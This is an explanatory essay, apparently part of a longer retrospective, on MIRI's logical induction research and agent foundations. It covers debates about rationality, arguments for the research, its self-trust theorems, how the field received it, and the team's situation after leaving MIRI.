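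Ngo listed several beliefs that tend to go with realism. One is that, for any given evidence, there is an objectively correct degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Logical induction gives this little support. Two logical inductors can price the same sentence quite differently on any particular day, and they can disagree forever about a sentence that the axioms don't settle. Another belief on Ngo's list is that contradictory beliefs are very bad even when they do no visible harm. Later experiments favour Ngo on this point, because Paleka and colleagues removed contradictions from a language model's forecasts without reliably making them more accurate.

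Demski thought Ngo had misdescribed the disagreement. In 2020 he wrote that he too considered rationality more like fitness than momentum, but that this was no reason to stop studying it. Biologists had good reason to want a theory of evolution because it explained similarities across all the animals they knew. Demski wanted a theory that would do the same for reasoning.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the value of such a theory depended on how much people could build on it. Engineers can design a search engine without thinking about logic gates, because gates behave so predictably that many layers of design can rest on them. A less precise theory supports conclusions only about things close to it. Knowledge of evolution, for example, explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. Shah thought that MIRI's research was so far from ordinary machine learning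 that it would need the precision of logic gates to affect real systems, and he doubted that it would ever be that precise.

Demski pointed out that biologists had built a substantial theory of kin selection on the idea of fitness. He also argued that engineers can be confident in a system without predicting everything it does, as long as their argument for its safety rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely. Shah answered that those assumptions would have to be about the system people actually built, which again required a theory that applied to that system.

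By the end, the two disagreed about less than they had expected. Both doubted that the theory would be ready in time to affect real AI. Demski worked on it anyway, because he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it. Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* notes that the participants never agreed on what they were disagreeing about. Ngo later wrote that he had changed his mind "dramatically" and held a view very close to the one he had criticised.

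The logical induction criterion is defined as exactly as momentum is in physics, and mathematicians can prove dozens of theorems from it. But, as with fitness in biology, the theory is much less informative about particular cases. What a logical inductor does on a given day depends on the order of its traders, and there are almost no general results about the effect of that order. The exact results describe the inductor's behavior in the long run, but anyone who wanted to use the theory would need to know about the next few days.

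### Four cases for the research

Issa Rice tried to sort out the arguments for HRAD in a 2020 post and later expanded it into a paper with David Manheim, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022). Rice and Manheim found four cases, which they called incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. They noted that supporters had sometimes used more than one, or hadn't made clear which they meant. The objections to logical induction affect the four cases very differently.

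Incidental utility is the claim that the research has some value for safety, whether or not it is the best use of anyone's time. Wei Dai, for instance, thought decision theory could help people recognise failures caused by an AI's flawed decision-making. People can learn something of this kind even from an algorithm that is far too slow to run. A more serious objection is that the research might do harm by helping people build powerful AI sooner. Dai gave this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory.

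Soares's 2018 answer, deconfusion, doesn't need a usable algorithm either. Rice and Manheim explain that it doesn't even need a finished theory, as long as researchers end up much less confused than they were. They quote Yudkowsky, who expected in 2016 that any technique people could adapt for a safe AI would have a very simple core, and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later". By that standard, people should discard details like LIA's search for prices. They also quote Demski, who wrote in 2018 that he didn't believe in a "true rationality out there in the world" but was still confused about what people use the word for. The objection about trained systems does count against this case. Clearer ideas about ideal reasoning may be too far removed from neural networks to help anyone align them, and research on machine learning or human psychology might clear up the same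 confusions.

Precise specification is the hope that researchers will understand reasoning well enough to build at least one advanced AI from the ground up and know why it is safe. All three objections apply to it, because the builders would need to find an algorithm that runs, know when to trust it, and finish before someone else built a more powerful system with deep learning. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents this way, but he did not say that this was his own goal.

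Kosoy suggested a compromise in the discussion of Rice's post. Researchers could prove that an impractical algorithm is safe, then use informal arguments and experiments to argue that a practical one is safe for similar reasons. Her example was Q-learning, the method of training by reward that Open Philanthropy's advisor had discussed. Mathematicians have proved that the basic version converges, but it is impractical for large problems. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the basic version's table of estimates with a neural network, worked even though nobody had proved that it converges. This is the best available model of how an algorithm like LIA could be useful. But basic Q-learning can solve a small maze, and nobody has shown LIA doing anything comparable.

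The most ambitious case, prediction, calls for a theory that could forecast roughly what any AI system would do, including a trained network. Precise specification requires people to understand only one system. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had argued for HRAD on the grounds of prediction, though some critics seemed to assume that this was MIRI's aim. John Wentworth, a researcher who worked independently of MIRI, did have this goal. LIA's running time is irrelevant to it, because nobody would run LIA to study a different system. The lack of dates for when LIA's guarantees take hold matters a great deal, since a forecast of what a system will eventually do is compatible with anything it does this year.

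The complaint that nobody can run LIA therefore most weakens the argument from precise specification. Taylor's 2017 argument for HRAD was roughly of this kind, so the complaint matters more than MIRI's later replies suggest. In 2018 Soares defended the research as deconfusion, and the complaint barely affects that defense.

### Trust in one's own future beliefs

If deconfusion is the standard, the theory must have clarified something obscure. One of the best candidates is self-trust. An AI that can rewrite itself, or just think for longer, has to decide how far to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet. An agent that insists on proof can't justify relying on them, because Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs without such a proof.

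Roughly, if a logical inductor were told that it would later give a claim a probability above 90 percent, it would already give the claim at least 90 percent. More precisely, suppose two tickets are on sale today. Ticket A pays $1 if a sentence φ is true and the price of φ on a chosen later day is above 90 cents. Ticket B pays 90 cents if that later price is above 90 cents, whether or not φ is true. By the theorem, ticket A must be worth at least as much as ticket B, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as the days pass.

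Suppose current prices imply a 20 percent chance that the later price will be above 90 cents. Ticket B is then worth 18 cents, so ticket A should be worth at least 18 cents. A price of 10 cents for ticket A would imply that the statement has only a 50 percent chance of being true when the market's later price for it is above 90 cents.

The proof takes two steps. Let φ count as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Let w be 1 if the later price is above 90 cents and 0 if it isn't, and let E stand for the market's estimate today. Then

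E(φ × w) ≈ E(later price of φ × w) ≥ 0.9 × E(w).

The left side is the value of ticket A, and the right side is the value of ticket B. The inequality holds because the later price is above 0.9 whenever w is 1. The approximate equality comes from a trading argument. Suppose the market kept valuing the left side a few cents below the middle. A trader could buy a claim on the left side and sell a claim on the middle. On the later day, the trader could sell the first claim for about what it owed on the second, and keep the original difference in price. By repeating this, the trader would exploit the market.

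Self-referential sentences complicate this. Suppose φ is "my price on the later day will be below 50 cents", and the threshold on the tickets is 50 cents instead of 90. If the later price is above 50 cents, φ is false, so trusting that price would be a mistake. The theorem therefore uses a w that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price climbs from the threshold to slightly above it. The market learns to price such a sentence so close to 50 cents that w stays near zero, which makes both tickets almost worthless, and the theorem still holds. A logical inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general while recognising that they will be unreliable about a paradox like φ.

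This is a real advance in understanding, and the explanation holds even if nobody runs LIA. But as with the other theorems, nobody can give a day by which the error will be small. The theorem also covers only beliefs, so it leaves open whether an AI's successor would act on the same goals.

Another theorem supports programmers' intuition that a program that seems frozen might still finish but isn't worth waiting for. If a program will run forever but the axioms can't prove it, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the program ever stopping doesn't approach zero. But for any computable limit on the number of steps, however fast it grows with the day number, the probability that the program will stop within that limit does approach zero.

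### Belief revision and embedded agents

Logical induction also changed Demski's view of how a rational person should revise their beliefs. On the usual Bayesian account, a rational person revises a probability only after learning some fact for certain. The standard defence is another Dutch book argument, but it assumes that the bookmaker knows beforehand how the person will revise their beliefs. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski pointed out that this is often false when a reasoner has limited computing power and can't know the result of a calculation before doing it. Such a reasoner can change its mind just by thinking for longer, without giving a bookmaker a way to guarantee a profit.

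One of the remaining rules is that beliefs must eventually settle down, which ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't guarantee. Suppose a Bayesian is certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time and considers the two equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever heads and tails are level, the probability of the two-thirds hypothesis is back at 50 percent, and the next toss moves it to 33 or 67. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, so a bookmaker could keep buying a ticket on the hypothesis for 33 cents and selling it back for 67. A logical inductor can't keep swinging like this, because some trader would profit from it in the same way.

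The Bayesian could add a fair coin to the list of hypotheses. Demski answered that other sequences would then cause the same trouble, such as one where each run of heads or tails is five times as long as the last. He also argued that a reasoner can't list every possibility if it is part of the world it is predicting. Two players of rock-paper-scissors can't each have a perfect model of the other, since either could work out what the other expects and do something else.

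The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had reached similar conclusions decades earlier, apparently starting with his doctoral work in the 1950s and without any interest in logical uncertainty. Demski gave him full credit, writing that Jeffrey's philosophy contained most of the same insights. Logical induction added a strong reason why a limited reasoner would need them, and an algorithm consistent with them. Demski had also hoped for practical new tools for reasoning with probabilities, but in the same 2020 essay he admitted, "I still don't have any of those things to offer."

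Logical induction also made only partial progress on embedded agency. A MIRI staff member, quoted by Rice and Manheim, described HRAD as an attempt to do without the usual simplifying assumptions about agents, such as that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and that it and its surroundings affect each other only through simple, fixed channels. Logical induction removes the first assumption, known as logical omniscience. But a logical inductor still receives all its theorems through one fixed channel, the deductive process, and nothing in the world can interfere with its market.

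### How widely people use it

Critics say that the theory has few adopters and no known use in a deployed system. The second point seems correct. The closest thing to an application is Dragonevskiy's experiment on small language models, which nobody has put into a product.

In 2022 Rice and Manheim wrote that none of the academic disciplines related to HRAD had embraced or fully evaluated it. Since then, Oesterheld and Conitzer have developed a theory of limited rationality with Demski, and *Math for AI safety* presented logical induction to mathematicians in 2026 as a current research tool. But many of the people who have built on logical induction worked with MIRI or write on the same forums as its researchers. Paleka and colleagues worked on a closely related problem but took their methods from elsewhere.

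The MIRI employee who answered questions about the 2025 fundraiser was much more positive. Speaking personally and not for MIRI, the employee said that the agent foundations team had felt "like it was a slam dunk at the time", that it had produced a lot of good research, and that many of its ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency in the broader AI sphere". That is a fair description of some discussions among people who work on AI alignment, but support for it is hard to find in the rest of the field. The employee also called a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing, so these judgements covered whether a project was worth trying as well as what it achieved.

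Others who knew the work judged it more harshly. After MIRI cut the team, a former MIRI researcher wrote that MIRI's agent foundations agenda was "now unambiguously a failed project". The researcher counted logical induction as progress but thought the group had never come close to its larger aim of reducing philosophical problems to computations an AI could carry out. Someone else, responding to praise of Garrabrant's work, thought logical induction was about as useful for alignment as "random philosophy", and expected most people to disagree.

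These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because they judge the agenda by different standards. It failed if the aim was a theory that people could use to build a safe AI, which is the standard used by those who call it a failure. Those who call it a success are mostly judging it by the fact that it answered at least one question that had been open since Good and Hacking.

### Can theory do without experiments?

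The argument continued after the team left MIRI. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) wrote that it was "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to this research. The powerful agents it concerns don't exist yet, and Altair thought researchers lacked understanding more than data. The theory of computation was the closest comparison. Once people had the idea of a computing machine, they could work out a great deal about what such machines can and can't do without building one. Altair placed the field between science, where a theory has to match observations, and mathematics, where it doesn't.

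In reply to the post, an anonymous commenter argued that people and present-day AI systems both behave like agents in some ways, and that anyone can run cheap experiments on a language model. If a theory of agents can't help us understand either, there is little reason to trust it about the first very powerful AI. Most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, but people remember the exceptions. Computation may also have been an unusually tidy subject, in which case the success of its theory is poor evidence that a theory of agency would succeed too.

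Another reader objected that many of science's basic concepts had come from thinking, citing Einstein's thought experiments, Turing machines and information theory. Most experiments lead nowhere too, so a high failure rate doesn't rule out a method. The commenter replied that those theories had lasted because scientists later tested them, and that theories that failed such tests were thrown away.

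For logical induction, the commenter has the stronger argument. "Logical Induction" ended by proposing an experiment, and in 2024 Paleka and colleagues showed that researchers can measure how much a trader could win from a real model's probabilities. At least the part of the theory that concerns exploitation could therefore be tested. But Altair's comparison does explain how Garrabrant and colleagues found the criterion, which they did without experiments.

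### After MIRI

Demski planned to continue the same line of research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he named his main project as tiling agents, the question of when a self-modifying agent will keep the properties that make it safe. He also described it as the question of when one intelligence can trust another, whether both are machines or one is a person. The project extends the theorem on self-trust from an agent's later beliefs to its later versions. After years of secrecy, he wanted to work in public and planned to open some of his research calls to anyone.

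Demski had no grant by August 2024 and opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a monthly sum. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier to make a salary, and others persuaded him to add a more expensive tier. At $50 a month, a hundred supporters would provide $60,000 a year.

The rest of the team had similar problems. An outside adviser hoped they would form their own organisation, but at first they had not agreed on a leader or a research plan. A new body called AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only small amounts, and it seemed that they would keep applying for money separately. MIRI had described them as continuing independently, but at this point they were mostly looking for grants.

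Research groups outside MIRI have taken up parts of the agenda. The mission of the research group Dovetail is to use "foundational mathematics research" to understand the nature of AI agents, as quoted in a response to Altair's post, also titled *Agent foundations*. Kosoy and Appel have continued to publish on incomplete models. The field has therefore continued without MIRI's support, though with less money in one place and no obvious successor to the 2016 result.

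### What else the same people could have done

The strongest alternative may have been a theory of agents based on learning theory. One researcher with a rival approach complained that MIRI had relied too much on logic and causal diagrams and had mostly ignored learning theory. The researcher thought MIRI had then taken its own slow progress as a sign that a good theory of agents was very far away, when one was more likely than not within a decade. Learning theorists already knew how to prove regret bounds in 2016, and Demski moved towards their methods about two years later. If MIRI had started with those methods, it might have produced fewer striking theorems about mathematics and more quantitative results.

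It is less clear that the same people would have done better in machine learning. MIRI started a machine learning programme in 2016 and gave it up as less tractable. Christiano, however, began with MIRI's approach and switched to training AI systems from human judgements, which became a standard step in building language models. His example shows that someone interested in these problems could have a large practical influence by leaving them, but he was unusually successful, so his example is weak evidence of what five others would have achieved.

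Around the time of the paper, one observer of the field argued that mainstream AI safety research was short of people, not money. If so, funding MIRI took little money from other projects, and the main loss was a few good mathematicians' time. Rice and Manheim report wide agreement that the field should support several approaches at once, since nobody knows which will work. That is a good reason to fund some agent foundations research, but it doesn't determine how much or for how long.

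A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, also defended MIRI's choice. Responding to the charge that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, the commenter argued that the plan "failed gracefully" because its first step was to solve agent foundations. MIRI got stuck on that theory and never built anything dangerous. Whether MIRI still had the plan in 2016 was in dispute.

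Ten years is a short time in which to judge basic research. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, and Shannon showed only in 1937 that engineers could use it to design electrical circuits. But MIRI wanted a theory before anyone built an AI more intelligent than people, and by its own account that deadline was getting closer. Delay therefore makes the theory less useful for the purpose donors funded.

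AI may shorten the wait. In 2024, the outsider who advised the team had argued that theorists should have their problems ready in case AI systems became able to help solve them. Two years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof. Mathematicians can now give AI systems questions that they can state exactly. "Logical Induction" left several, including how quickly a logical inductor's prices can settle for a given amount of computing time. Researchers cannot yet hand over the question that troubled Dewey and Shah, because nobody has stated exactly what it would mean for the theory to describe a trained network.
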